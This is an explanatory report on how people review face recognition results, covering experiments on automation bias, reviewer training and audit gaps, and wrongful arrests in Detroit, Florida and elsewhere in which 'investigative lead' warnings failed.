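Some participants worked with a system that started out accurate and then got worse. On the moderate pairs, the scores of those who got no warning fell from 71 to 67 per cent, while the scores of those who were notified each time the system changed fell from 70 to 69. Estévez-Almenzar and colleagues conclude that a simple notice can prevent automation bias. This is weak evidence for that conclusion, because the two drops differ by only three points, the groups had 20 people each, and individual scores varied widely within them.

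### Less time and covered faces

Passport officers and shop guards often have only seconds to compare two faces. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed 129 people 78 pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds each. After each pair disappeared, participants judged whether the faces showed the same person and rated their confidence. They then saw the system's answer and made a final decision without seeing the faces again.

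People's first answers were right 65.3 per cent of the time and their final answers 78.9 per cent, compared with 92.3 per cent for the system alone. People gained most from the system when they had seen the faces for only two seconds. They reversed their first answer on 17.7 per cent of those pairs, compared with 14.8 per cent of the pairs they had seen for ten seconds. The system made up for most of the lost viewing time, so final accuracy was nearly the same after two seconds (77.6 per cent) as after ten (79.8 per cent).

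Hua and colleagues also expected hurried participants to accept more of the system's errors. On pairs that the system got wrong, accuracy fell by 44 per cent of its initial level after a two-second view, 45 per cent after five seconds and 31 per cent after ten. This roughly fits the prediction, but the differences were not statistically significant, and each person saw only two errors at each viewing time. An earlier version of the experiment with an easier test found no significant effects of time pressure. Hurried people do rely on the system more, but it is still unclear whether they also accept more of its mistakes.

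Participants' confidence in their first answer made a clearer difference. When the system was wrong, they switched to its answer on 33 per cent of the pairs where they had called their first answer a guess, but only 6.7 per cent of those where they had felt definite. The experiment did not let participants go back to the photographs, as an unsure reviewer could in practice.

Covering part of a face has a similar effect. In *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022) asked 150 people to judge 12 pairs of faces. Some saw uncovered faces, and others saw the same pairs with a digital mask over one face. The researchers assigned the system's answers at random, so the answers held no information about the faces, and any shift in people's judgments towards them was due to influence alone.

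To measure the shift, they used the criterion, a standard measure of how much evidence someone needs before answering "same". If *H* is the share of same-person pairs that people call "same" and *F* the share of different-person pairs that they wrongly call "same", the criterion is:

$$c=-\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H)+z(F)]$$

Here *z* converts each share into a position on a normal (bell-shaped) curve. A higher *c* means people are more reluctant to answer "same". The system's influence is *c* when the system answers "different" minus *c* when it answers "same". This difference was 0.21 for uncovered faces and 0.45 for masked ones.

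With masked faces, participants wrongly accepted 13 per cent of different-person pairs when the system's answer was "different" and 33 per cent when it was "same". Without masks, the figures were 16 and 21 per cent. Participants were less accurate with masked faces but just as confident, so they apparently didn't notice how much they were relying on the system's answer.

Barragan and colleagues then tested a possible remedy on another 497 people, telling some that the system was right 65 per cent of the time and others that it was right 95 per cent of the time. Its answers were again random. With masked faces, the system's influence was 0.16 in the first group and 0.25 in the second, both well below the earlier 0.45. The researchers recommend making reviewers aware that algorithms make errors.

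The evidence is mixed on whether telling reviewers about the system's accuracy helps. The 0.45 came from a separate and much smaller sample. Telling people a different accuracy figure did not change how many pairs they judged correctly, and Carragher and Hancock found no significant difference in performance between people who knew their system's accuracy and people who did not. A warning may make reviewers less ready to follow the system, but that does not make them better at telling two faces apart.

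### When lower accuracy is worth it

All the comparisons with "the system alone" weight false matches and missed matches equally. In the case of the man in the shop's footage, a missed match may leave the theft unsolved, while a false match could put the wrong person in jail. A reviewer who lowers overall accuracy can still be worth having if the remaining errors do less harm.

In the study by Barragan and colleagues, when the system's answer was "same" and the faces were uncovered, participants rejected 79 per cent of the different-person pairs and 18 per cent of the same-person pairs. As a rough illustration, suppose that a system reports 1,000 matches, of which 50 are false, and a reviewer rejects them at these rates. The reviewer would reject about 40 of the 50 false matches and 171 of the 950 correct ones. The share of correct decisions would fall from 95 per cent to about 82, but only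 about ten innocent people would remain under suspicion. The review is worthwhile if one false match does more than about 4.3 times as much harm as one lost match. At the rates for masked faces, a false match would have to do nearly 12 times as much harm.

The experiments show that human review stops some false matches, misses others and rejects a good many correct ones. Many people would accept those wrong rejections to avoid a wrongful arrest. At an airport they also do little harm, because a genuine traveller whom an officer doubts can usually show another document.

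The 79 per cent figure is probably too high for real false matches. Barragan and colleagues point out that modern commercial algorithms make no errors on any of the pairs in their study. When an algorithm with a strict threshold does match two strangers, they are likely to look very much alike. Missed matches often have causes that a person can see at once, such as a mask, an injury or a poor photograph. Human review may therefore help people the system failed to recognise more than people it wrongly matched.

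There are exceptions. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* notes that even very accurate algorithms sometimes match faces of different races or sexes.<br>

A reviewer should catch most errors of that kind, although Carragher and Hancock's third experiment suggests that even obvious mistakes are harder to reject when the system has given them as its answer.

### Would trained reviewers do better?

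Almost all the participants in these experiments were untrained members of the public, and no one's freedom depended on their answers. Estévez-Almenzar and colleagues offered a 30 per cent bonus for getting more than 80 per cent of the pairs right, but that incentive is very different from the responsibility of naming a suspect.

Higher stakes could make reviewers look longer, which might help them correct the system's errors without overturning its right answers. But higher stakes could also just make reviewers more reluctant to confirm any match, so that they reject more false matches but also more correct ones, as the reviewer in the last example did. Participants in Carragher and Hancock's experiments already tended to answer "different" when they worked alone. This tendency weakened in the second half, both with and without the system, so reviewers might become less cautious over a long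 shift whatever the screen shows.

Job experience alone is unlikely to make up the difference. Facial examiners and super-recognisers might well beat an accurate system more often than the public did, but these experiments did not test either group with the system's answer in view.

Real reviewers also see errors far less often than participants in these studies did, and rare errors tend to be harder to spot. The accurate systems in the studies were wrong on between one pair in 42 and one pair in ten, because the researchers needed enough mistakes to measure.

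## Can reviewers pick the right face, or none, from a list of candidates?

In the case of the stolen bank card, the reviewer has a page of faces to compare with the frame from the shop. A single pair of faces has two possible answers, "same" and "different", while a list of 20 candidates has 21, because the reviewer can pick any one of them or reject them all. Even when the thief is on the list, the reviewer can pick someone else or wrongly decide that he isn't there.

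### Why a list is harder than a pair

The strangers on a candidate list are lookalikes that the search has picked out, and each one gives the reviewer another chance to make a mistake. Let *q* be the probability that the reviewer mistakes any one of these strangers for the thief. If the mistakes were independent, the probability that at least one of *n* strangers would fool the reviewer is:

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

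With *q* at 5 per cent, this comes to 34 per cent for eight strangers, 64 per cent for 20 and 92 per cent for 50. The real risk should grow more slowly, because faces lower down the list usually look less like the probe image, but it does seem to grow. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025) cites research by Heyer, Semmler and Hendrickson (2018) which found that longer lists make people less accurate.

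An investigator's trust in the reviewer's pick should also depend on how often the right person is on the list. New York police compare probe images with a gallery of arrest and parole photographs, according to the NYPD's published policy, *Facial Recognition* (2026), so a thief with no arrest record probably isn't in that gallery.

Let *p* be the share of lists that contain the right person. On those lists, the reviewer picks him with probability *h* and picks somebody else with probability *m*. On the remaining lists, the reviewer picks somebody with probability *f*. The share of picks that are correct is:

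$$\frac{p\,h}{p\,(h+m)+(1-p)\,f}$$

In an invented example, a reviewer has an *h* of 50 per cent, an *m* of 20 per cent and an *f* of 40 per cent. If nine lists in ten contain the right person, 67 per cent of this reviewer's picks are correct. The figure falls to 45 per cent if half the lists contain the right person, and to 12 per cent if one in ten does. A police force can't easily find out what share of its lists contain the right person, because it would have to identify every unknown person in its probe images.

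A candidate list resembles a police lineup but lacks its main protection, the "fillers" whom the police know to be innocent. A properly built lineup has one suspect, and everyone else is a filler. A witness who guesses at random from a lineup of six will pick a filler five times out of six, and the police will know the witness is wrong. Everyone on a candidate list is a possible suspect, and Stewart and Kukucka quote a description of this kind of list as "a multiple-choice test with no wrong answer". A reviewer who guesses will always produce a name to investigate, and nothing about the choice will show that it was a guess.

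The reviewer does have one advantage over the witness. The reviewer can compare both pictures on the screen, while the witness has to rely on memory.

### Eight faces from the passport office

The Australian Passport Office searches its existing photographs for each new applicant's face, to find people who already hold a passport under another name. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) based a test on this task. Commercial software searched more than a million passport photographs and returned the eight faces most similar to the applicant's. On half of the lists, the researchers replaced the face ranked least similar with an earlier photograph of the applicant. They shuffled the positions of the faces. Participants had to pick out the applicant or answer that the applicant was absent.

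In the first experiment, 36 students each judged 300 lists with no time limit. They were right on 45.1 per cent of the lists for applicants in their forties, 41.1 per cent for adolescents and young adults, and 39.0 per cent for children. A person who answered "absent" every time would have scored 50 per cent, but would never have caught a fraud. The students found some of the applicants but also picked many strangers.

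People did much better on an older test that White and colleagues describe. Bruce and colleagues showed participants ten faces at a time, photographed minutes apart from the target picture, and the error rate was 30 per cent. Ageing explains part of the difference, because the two passport photographs of each adult in White and colleagues' test were taken 9.7 years apart on average. But ageing can only matter when the applicant is on the list, and the error rate was about as high when the applicant was absent. White and colleagues attribute the errors in the absent cases to the software, which found closer lookalikes in its huge stock of photographs than researchers had found by hand in small ones.

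A side result from a second experiment fits this explanation. Participants were right on 52.3 per cent of lists for non-white applicants and 48.1 per cent for white ones, although people usually find faces of another race harder to match. About three quarters of Australian passport holders are white, so the software had many more potential lookalikes for white applicants. The researchers had not set out to test this and suggest the larger pool only as a possible reason.

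That second experiment also compared members of the public with the passport office's staff. Each person judged 180 lists and had 18 seconds per list.

| Group | People | Lists judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport officers who review candidate lists | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

The passport officers did no better than people who had never seen a candidate list, although they had been in the job for an average of eight years and staff in their role checked about 60 lists a day. Accuracy had no relation to years of service, and the officers' individual scores ranged from 20 to 85 per cent. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, White, Kemp and colleagues (2014) had passport officers compare photographs with the people standing in front of them. The officers accepted 14 per cent of the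 "fraudulent" photographs, so the list format alone doesn't explain the poor results.

The specialist examiners were 25 percentage points better than the untrained group at rejecting lists that did not contain the applicant and 18 points better at finding applicants who were there. When the applicant was there, they wrongly answered "none" about as often as everyone else did. But they picked the wrong face much less often, so a police force with reviewers like these would put fewer strangers under suspicion. Still, there were only seven examiners, and they got nearly a third of the lists wrong.

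The experiment can't show why the examiners did better. The passport office had no formal selection test at the time, but people who were good at the work may have been more likely to stay in it. The examiners also had more training, discussed cases with colleagues and received feedback on their decisions, any of which might have helped.

White and colleagues suggest halving a benchmark score to estimate the combined accuracy of the software and its user. In a NIST test, their algorithm placed the right person among its top eight candidates about 90 per cent of the time, so the estimate would be 45 per cent. This method is too rough to apply to a police search. Passport photographs meet strict quality rules, and a frame from a shop's camera would usually be harder to compare. But the thief's last arrest photograph may be much less than ten years old. A police reviewer can also take longer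 than 18 seconds, although the students in the first experiment had no time limit and scored no higher.

The researchers put the applicant on half the lists to get enough examples of each kind. In practice, by one estimate they cite, about one passport application in 400 is fraudulent. An officer may go weeks without seeing a true match, and people tend to overlook things they rarely find.

### The pull of the first candidate

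Shuffling removed the software's ranking, which reviewers normally see. Research on fingerprints suggests that the ranking influences even trained professionals. Fingerprint examiners use software that searches a database for prints resembling one from a crime scene and returns them in order of similarity. Stewart and Kukucka describe an experiment by Dror, Wertheim and colleagues (2012), who ran such searches but shuffled the results before passing them to examiners. The examiners spent more time on whichever print came first. They also declared it a match more often, whether or not it was one.

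In face searches, too, software ranks close lookalikes from a large database and a person decides whether one of them is right. The fingerprint examiners were professionals, so inexperience can't explain the effect, and there is little reason to expect police reviewers to avoid it. The effect could be even larger with faces, because studies of fingerprints, bite marks and polygraph charts found that outside information swayed examiners most when the evidence was hard to read. Faces can be harder to compare than fingerprints, whose patterns last for life, because they change with age, expression and the angle of the camera.

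A reviewer choosing between candidates is often right to favour the first, but the ranking does not help them decide whether to choose anyone at all. The algorithm that the FBI selected in 2018 ranked the right person first in more than 99 per cent of test searches, so a reviewer who always picked the top face would do very well with clear pictures of people on file. If the person in the picture were not on file, the same habit would produce a false match every time, because the algorithm always ranks someone first.

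### Random scores and an invented criminal record

Stewart and Kukucka tested whether the information beside a candidate's photograph influences reviewers in a similar way. They recruited 156 US adults online, paid them $2.65 each and told them the study compared two face recognition programs. They excluded seven people who guessed its real purpose, leaving 149. Each participant acted as a police examiner in two robbery cases.

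Each case had a probe image from a real criminal investigation and three candidates. The researchers had found the candidates by searching the internet for people who looked like the suspect, but presented them as the software's results. All three were presumably innocent. Participants saw each candidate next to the probe image for as long as they liked and rated the resemblance from 1 to 7. They then named one candidate as the robber or chose "none of them", which was the only right answer.

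In one case, the three faces had "biometric confidence scores" of 98, 90 and 84. The researchers told participants that a higher score meant the algorithm had found the face more similar to the probe image, but had assigned the scores at random. In the other case, each face appeared with a randomly assigned fact about the man's life. One had convictions for similar crimes, one had been in prison during the robbery and one had served in the Coast Guard.

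| Information beside the face | Average similarity rating | Share of identifications |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 98 | 4.21 | 34.5% |
| Score of 90 | 3.58 | 31.8% |
| Score of 84 | 3.20 | 33.6% |
| Convictions for similar crimes | 3.53 | 51.2% |
| In prison at the time | 3.22 | 26.2% |
| Served in the Coast Guard | 3.14 | 22.6% |

Giving a face the top score rather than the bottom one raised its rated similarity to the robber by about one point on the seven-point scale. But the people who named someone chose each of the three men almost equally often, so the scores had no measurable effect on whom they accused.

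This result is uncertain because only 110 people named someone in this case. Among people naming someone, the true share who would pick the top-scoring man could plausibly be between about 26 and 44 per cent, and the study could have missed a moderate effect. The face scored 98 also always came first and the face scored 84 last, as on a ranked list, so some of the effect on the ratings may have come from the position of the faces, as it did with the fingerprints.

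The criminal record had a large effect on choices. Of the 84 people who named someone in that case, 43 named the man with the convictions, compared with the 28 expected from an even split. The record had a smaller effect on the similarity ratings. People rated him significantly more similar to the robber than they rated the man from the Coast Guard, but the overall difference among the three men narrowly missed statistical significance. Some participants may have reasoned that a man with earlier robberies was the most likely of the three to be the robber, whatever he looked like.

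An investigator might reasonably consider a suspect's record along with other evidence. But if the reviewer has already considered it when comparing the two faces, the investigator counts it twice, because the reviewer's judgement appears to be independent of the record.

Twenty-two people accused the man who was in prison when the robbery happened. Stewart and Kukucka suspect that some of them noticed the word "prison" but missed the dates. Many participants were not paying close attention. When the researchers asked them afterwards which of six statements about the candidates were true, only 21 of the 149 made fewer than two mistakes. The researchers kept everyone in the analysis, and they argue that inattention would make the measured effects smaller than the real ones.

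A more basic problem is that most participants named an innocent man, 74 per cent in the case with the scores and 57 per cent in the case with the biographies. The faces were not very similar. When 91 students rated their similarity in a pilot study, all six candidates averaged below 4, the middle of the scale. A search of millions of photographs would usually find closer lookalikes.

Participants may have expected the robber to be among the three, since the researchers had asked them to find him. Stewart and Kukucka cite some evidence that professional examiners accuse people less readily, but White and colleagues found no significant difference of this kind in their passport test. Their examiners picked fewer wrong faces mainly because they were better at telling faces apart.

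Because the robber was never among the candidates, the study can't show how often a score helps people find the right man. A genuine score would do so at least some of the time, unlike a random one. The two cases also differed in more than the kind of information given. The men shown with scores were all white, the men shown with biographies were all Black, and 69 per cent of participants were white. People generally find faces of another race harder to compare, which may leave them more open to outside information. The criminal record may therefore have influenced choices more than the scores did either because it was a story rather than a number, or because most participants were judging faces of another race.

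The participants were also untrained, and each of them saw only two lists. Training might make reviewers more accurate without making them less suggestible. Stewart and Kukucka describe an experiment by Dror and Charlton (2006) in which fingerprint examiners changed 17 per cent of their earlier decisions when they judged the same prints again after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. In a mock crime scene study by van den Eeden, de Poot and van Koppen (2019), misleading information influenced experienced investigators as much as students. Neither study involved faces, but both make it doubtful that a professional reviewer could ignore a criminal record on the screen.

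### Who reviews the lists?

In the passport test, specialists were right about 70 per cent of the time and ordinary officers about 50 per cent. Many police users of face recognition are closer to the ordinary officers, and some have had less preparation. In a 2023 report that Stewart and Kukucka cite, GAO found that only 5 per cent of the FBI agents who used the technology had completed formal training. It also found that untrained users at seven federal agencies had run nearly 60,000 searches.

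These figures seem to conflict with the FBI's rule that users of its mugshot database must first train in face comparison. But the GAO report is about "facial recognition services" and may not cover searches of the bureau's own database. The FBI's rule offers little protection if agents can use another system without training.

In England and Wales, an investigator who wants to identify someone sends the picture to a person trained to use face recognition, according to *Police use of facial recognition*, a UK government guide. That training may not be recent. In a Home Office survey of 779 users of the Police National Database, which holds the custody photographs that forces search, nearly two-thirds could not recall any training on face recognition in the past year, according to Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*. About a third wrongly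 thought that a match meets the legal standard for evidence of identification, or were unsure. Only 13 per cent of eligible users answered the survey, so the true proportions could be different, and some respondents may have trained in earlier years.

A national inspection published alongside the survey found a similar problem among the investigators who receive the results. *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*, a statement from HMICFRS, the police inspectorate for England and Wales, reports that investigators did not always get the training they needed to understand what the technology can and cannot do. They do not normally run the search, but they have to recognise a poor result when they receive one.

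More training or practice might not make either group much better at comparing faces. Stewart and Kukucka point out that people learn from experience only if they find out whether they were right. A police reviewer may never hear what happened to a lead. If the investigator drops it, the reviewer can't tell whether the suspect was innocent or the evidence was too thin.

Audits could supply some of this missing feedback, but British forces often fail to complete even the ones they are supposed to do. National rules require forces to examine 1 per cent of their search records. LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* gives the results that the inspectors cited for England and Wales:

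| What happened | Forces |
|---|---|
| Audited the required number of records | 2 |
| Audited more than the required number | 10 |
| Had not appointed an auditor | 7 |
| Had an auditor who could not access the database | 2 |
| Sent in incomplete information or none | 22 |

If these groups do not overlap, only 12 of 43 forces showed they had done enough. Even a completed audit would reveal wrong identifications only if the auditor compared the faces again or followed the case to its outcome.

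New York's police have stricter written rules. A second person must review a candidate and a supervisor must approve the result before it goes to an investigator. In a 2025 letter, *Violations of NYPD’s Facial Recognition Policies*, the Legal Aid Society, which provides free legal defence, asked for an investigation. The city's inspector general for the police then examined how the review process works. In a report published on 17 November 2026, the inspector general found gaps in training, oversight and record keeping, according to The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report*.

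The department's Facial Identification Section ran about 26,000 analyses in 2025, according to Biometric Update's *NYPD facial recognition oversight gaps exposed after 26,000 searches*. The clearest evidence of missing checks comes from a different unit, the Intelligence Division, where about 33 per cent of the searches recorded in 2024 and 2025 carried a note that no supervisor had reviewed them. The inspector general acknowledged that the written requirements were ambiguous, so some of these searches may not have broken a rule. The department says it has since moved the division's searches to a single centre and their records into a central system.

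The inspector general also found that some units authorised to run searches had not documented their peer reviews. Some of these reviews may well have taken place, but without a record, nobody can check whether the second reviewer agreed with the first, or already knew the first reviewer's answer when comparing the faces.

The department's software includes editing tools that its policy does not permit, such as a paintbrush. Officials acknowledged that some former investigators had edited images extensively but said that current staff do not. If a reviewer compares candidates with an altered probe image, a resemblance may come partly from the editing, and a second reviewer who sees the same altered image is likely to find the same resemblance. A 2025 city law requires the police to keep the original and altered photographs, record the changes and audit their use of face recognition every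 year.

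## Does calling a result a lead stop people from treating it as proof?

After a reviewer picks a face from the candidate list, an investigator receives a name, usually with a warning that it is only a lead. Psychologists have studied part of the effect such a warning can have by varying what people are told about a suggested answer before they compare the faces.

### Labels that people try to ignore

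Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, ran three experiments with 30 students each. Every student judged 210 pairs of faces, of which 195 showed the same person. Each pair had a label beside it that read "same", "different" or "unresolved". The "unresolved" label imitated a passport gate that could not reach a decision. In the first two experiments, 60 per cent of the labels were right, 20 per cent wrong and 20 per cent "unresolved". The students knew that most labels were right and some were wrong.

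In the first experiment, the researchers told students to ignore the labels. In the second, they told students to check each pair carefully before deciding. The table shows how often students judged the faces correctly.

| Instruction | What the faces showed | Right label | "Unresolved" | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the labels | Same person | 81% | 76% | 72% |
| Ignore the labels | Different people | 69% | 63% | 61% |
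| Check each pair carefully | Same person | 85% | 74% | 66% |
| Check each pair carefully | Different people | 70% | 69% | 48% |

Students told to ignore the labels still did eight or nine points worse when the label was wrong. Among students checking each pair, the gap was about 20 points, and they accepted the label on more than half of the pairs that showed two different people but were labelled "same". The instruction to ignore the labels may have helped, but the difference between the two experiments on wrongly labelled pairs was not statistically significant.

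In the third experiment, Fysh and Bindemann first gave students a reason to trust the labels. They included no wrong labels in the first two thirds of the task and, for the first third, told students after each answer whether they were correct. When wrong labels appeared in the final third, students were less accurate on wrongly labelled pairs than on correctly labelled ones, by 25 percentage points for pairs of the same person and 39 for pairs of different people. The 39-point figure is uncertain because each student saw only one wrongly labelled pair of different people. Still, the experiment suggests that after a long run of good results, officers may learn to disregard any warning they read every day.

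Of the three labels, "unresolved" comes closest to leaving the decision open. When students checked pairs showing different people, they were right 69 per cent of the time with this label and 48 per cent of the time when the label was wrongly "same". Giving no answer avoided most of the harm of a wrong label, which a lead can't do because it still names someone.

In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, John Howard and two colleagues tested whether the source of an answer matters. They recruited 376 volunteers and excluded 33 who misjudged pairs of well-known celebrities. The rest rated 12 pairs of faces on a seven-point scale, from certain they were different people to certain they were the same person. One group saw only the faces. The other two also saw a label beside each pair, either "same person" or "different people". The researchers told one of these groups that a computer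 had made the decision and the other that a person had. For each pair, half of the volunteers in these two groups saw "same person" and half saw "different people".

Volunteers called 25 per cent of the different-person pairs the same person when the label said they were, 17 per cent when it did not, and 19 per cent when there was no label. The labels moved the average rating by 0.39 of a point. The researchers also describe the shift as a full step on the scale, because near the middle a label could turn "I am not sure" into "I am somewhat certain this is the same person". The labels changed how much resemblance people wanted to see before they answered "same", but the researchers found no sign that they made people worse at telling faces apart.

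The stated source of a label made almost no difference to its effect. A "same" label raised wrong acceptances by 8.7 points over a "different" label when volunteers were told it came from a computer, and by 8.3 points when they were told it came from a person. Distrusting the source did not protect volunteers from the label. Beforehand, 18 per cent of those asked about other people's ability to identify someone said they did not trust it, compared with 8 per cent of those asked about computers.

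Neither experiment tested the effect of calling the system an "assistant" or its answer a "lead". A direct test of "lead" would show all participants the same false matches, call them "matches" for half and "leads" for the rest, and count how many each group accepted. The result on sources gives some reason to expect little effect from calling the system an "assistant", since that also changes how people think of the system without changing its answer.

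These experiments also could not show whether the word "lead" makes an investigator look for other evidence, because the participants saw only faces. The main evidence on that question comes from police cases.

### How a lead on Robert Williams became a warrant

The printed warning was very clear in the case of Robert Williams, a Black man from a suburb of Detroit. Most of this account comes from the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023), in which his lawyers set out allegations against the city and a detective. Detroit later settled without admitting liability.

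On 2 October 2018, a man stole five watches from a Shinola shop in Detroit. Security cameras filmed him from above, in poor light, with a baseball cap shading his face. Five months later, a detective chose a still from the footage as the probe image, and the Michigan State Police ran the search. Jennifer Coulson, a trained examiner for the state, picked Williams from hundreds of candidates. In testimony quoted in The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025), she said she "loved his facial hair growth pattern" and the thickness of his lips and cheeks.

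The state police sent Detroit an "Investigative Lead Report" on 11 March 2019. The report stated in bold capitals that it was not a positive identification or probable cause to arrest, and that police needed to investigate further. The words "INVESTIGATIVE LEAD ONLY" were in red. The report did not give a similarity score or show the other candidates. Its picture of Williams came from an expired driving licence. The state also had his newer licence photo, but the search had not returned it as a likely match.

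Detective Donald Bussa took over the case in May. By then, Detroit had new procedures that required a second examiner to review such leads, but nobody went back to review this one. Bussa tried to show a photo lineup to the shop's staff, including a salesperson who had talked to the thief face to face for about 25 seconds, but the company did not want to make its employees appear in court.

Bussa turned instead to a security consultant who had not been in the shop and knew the thief only from the footage. Another detective had already told her that face recognition had produced a match. She compared six photographs with a still from the video while both detectives stood beside her, and she picked Williams.

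Bussa wrote his request for an arrest warrant the same day. In it, he wrote that face recognition "came back with a hit for suspect Robert Julian-Borchak Williams". He also reported the consultant's choice but did not mention that she had never seen the thief in person. A supervisor with no investigative experience signed the request. Prosecutors and a magistrate then approved it, although Bussa had not sent them the video.

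Police arrested Williams outside his home on 9 January 2020, in front of his wife and daughters, and held him for about 30 hours. Bussa had not checked where Williams was on the day of the theft. According to Williams's lawyers, he was driving home from work outside Detroit when it took place. Police had a number plate from other thefts that Bussa thought the same man had committed, and it had no connection to Williams.

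Detroit's police chief at the time, James Craig, called this "clearly sloppy, sloppy investigative work". A careful detective would probably look for more evidence even without a warning, so the warning's value depends on how it affects careless detectives. In this case, the warning appeared in red capitals on the document that started the inquiry, but it had no visible effect on the warrant request five months later.

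### Two Florida cases

The Williams report had no score, but in two later cases from the Jacksonville area the match had a high percentage score. In one, police in Jacksonville Beach were looking for a man who had tried to lure a child away from a McDonald's. An investigator at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office, a separate force, ran grainy surveillance pictures through face recognition software, which returned Robert Dillon, reportedly as a 93 per cent match.

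Dillon told police that he had been more than 300 miles away. According to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*, police used the match as their key evidence against this alibi. The authorities later cleared him, and in June 2026 he became a plaintiff in an ACLU lawsuit against the Jacksonville Beach police and others. CBS News dates the arrest to 2023, but the ACLU dates it to August 2024.

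The second case began in April 2025, when a man in Jacksonville bought a car from someone he had met in a supermarket car park and then learned it was stolen. Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* reports that investigators ran surveillance footage through face recognition, which returned Jalil Richardson as an 85 per cent match. Richardson lived 400 miles away in Charlotte, North Carolina, and his time cards showed he was at work when the seller was in Jacksonville.

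Reason identified only one other investigative step, a photo lineup that investigators showed to the witness and the witness's brother. Police arrested Richardson in North Carolina. He spent 33 days in custody there and another 53 in Jacksonville before prosecutors dropped the charges in May 2026. He said he had lost his job, his house and custody of two of his children.

A detective who mistakes an "85 per cent match" for an 85 per cent chance of guilt has a reason to doubt the time cards. But the time cards were evidence about whether Richardson had been in Florida at all, which the score could not show.

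The sheriff's office replied that face recognition is "just one tool in a large toolbox" and that it was wrong to assume the technology had decided Richardson's arrest. Sheriff T.K. Waters had said of Dillon's case that he would probably throw out an officer who offered a face recognition hit as probable cause. The office may have had evidence against Richardson that it has not made public. If it had only the hit and the lineup, though, Waters's rule would not have prevented the arrest, because the officers could truthfully say they had more than the hit.

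Distance should have raised doubts about Angela Lipps too. U.S. Marshals arrested her in Tennessee in July 2025 on a warrant that police in Fargo, North Dakota, had obtained. According to the ACLU's Yu and Wessler, police appear not to have investigated whether she could have been in the city or state of the crime when it happened.

In other cases, officers could have seen the mismatch by looking at the person. Yu and Wessler report that Michael Oliver, whom Detroit police arrested in 2019, had tattoos covering his arms that the suspect lacked. Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant when Detroit police arrested her for a carjacking. Trevis Williams, arrested in New York in 2025, was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the suspect. A face search does not account for these physical differences, so someone has to check for them separately.

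### How the warning gets lost

A warning can also disappear when one person passes the result to another, as happened in the case of Kimberlee Williams, who lived in Oklahoma and had never been to Maryland. Yu and Wessler describe how a bank investigator looking into fraudulent withdrawals in Maryland emailed a picture of the suspect to a national list of police and private investigators. Someone on the list ran a search and replied with Williams's name.

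The investigator told police in one Maryland county that the name came from face recognition software, but did not say who had run the search or how. Police in two other counties learned only that someone had "recognized" the woman as a suspect in the first county's case, which made a search result of unknown quality sound like an identification by a person. Detectives compared the photographs themselves, thought the women looked similar and obtained warrants, and Williams spent six months in jail.

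Police sometimes describe results in stronger terms than "lead". *Police Say a Simple Warning Will Prevent Face Recognition Wrongful Arrests* (Wessler, 2024) cites an Indiana warrant application in which a detective claimed to have used Clearview AI's software "to positively identify the female suspect". The Washington Post found a police report that called an uncorroborated result a "100% match". In many of the cases it reviewed, the complaint stated that police had identified the suspect but not how. A judge who reads such a document can't tell from it that the result came with a warning.

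Clare Garvie, who trains defence lawyers on the technology, argued in a 2023 article for NACDL that a search result is often a lead "only on paper". In practice, she wrote, it has often been the main or only evidence of who committed the crime. She also pointed out that the warning doesn't tell investigators how reliable a lead is. They need to know this to decide how much more evidence the lead requires, but nobody had measured it for real police searches.

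According to the ACLU of Maryland, police had received a warning in most of the known wrongful arrests. Wessler concludes that such warnings don't work, and lists trust in computers, poor training, pressure to close cases, racism and a lack of consequences as possible causes. These causes call for different remedies. Clearer wording might help an officer who misunderstands the result, but it would do little for one who is in a hurry and expects no penalty.

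### Why a lineup seems to confirm the match

Many police policies call for corroboration, and a witness who picks the suspect from a lineup appears to provide it. Yu and Wessler count at least seven wrongful arrests that followed such an identification. The case of the stolen bank card shows that a witness can pick the wrong person without being careless.

Suppose the thief has no photograph in the police database, and the reviewer picks a stranger who resembles him. The detective then puts the stranger's photograph in a lineup with five innocent fillers. Police usually choose fillers who look broadly like the suspect, but the suspect is there because he looks like the thief.

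If a face recognition search returns a stranger who looks like the thief, a detective may show his photo with five others to a shop assistant who saw the thief. The stranger is likely to be the closest to her memory, so she picks him. The detective records the search result and her identification as two pieces of evidence, but both come from the same resemblance. She would probably have picked the man the search returned whether he was the thief or only looked like him.

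How much a witness's choice should count depends on how much likelier it is when the suspect is guilty. Let *h* be the probability that the witness picks him if he is the thief, and *w* the probability that she picks him if he is not. Her choice changes the odds of guilt as follows:

$$\text{odds after the lineup}=\text{odds before}\times\frac{h}{w}$$

In an invented example, a witness picks the real thief 60 per cent of the time when he is in the lineup, and picks somebody 60 per cent of the time when he is not. If the innocent suspect looks no more like the thief than the fillers do, each of the six men in the lineup without the thief has a 10 per cent chance of being picked. The ratio *h*/*w* is then 60/10, or 6, so a suspect who was 50 per cent likely to be guilty before the lineup is 86 per cent likely to be guilty once the witness picks him.

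Suppose the software found the suspect, and he looks so much like the thief that the witness would pick him 40 per cent of the time even if he were innocent. The ratio falls to 1.5, and the same choice raises the probability of guilt only to 60 per cent. If she could not tell the two men apart at all, the ratio would be 1 and her choice would not change the probability of guilt. The detective can't tell these cases apart, because a witness who picks the suspect from six photographs looks equally convincing in all of them.

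Gary Wells, a psychologist who studies eyewitness errors, similarly told the Post that police who put a suspect found by the software into a lineup may, knowingly or not, in effect "trick" the witness. In 2023, after Detroit's third known wrongful arrest involving face recognition, the city's police chief, James White, accepted that going straight from a search to a lineup could taint the lineup.

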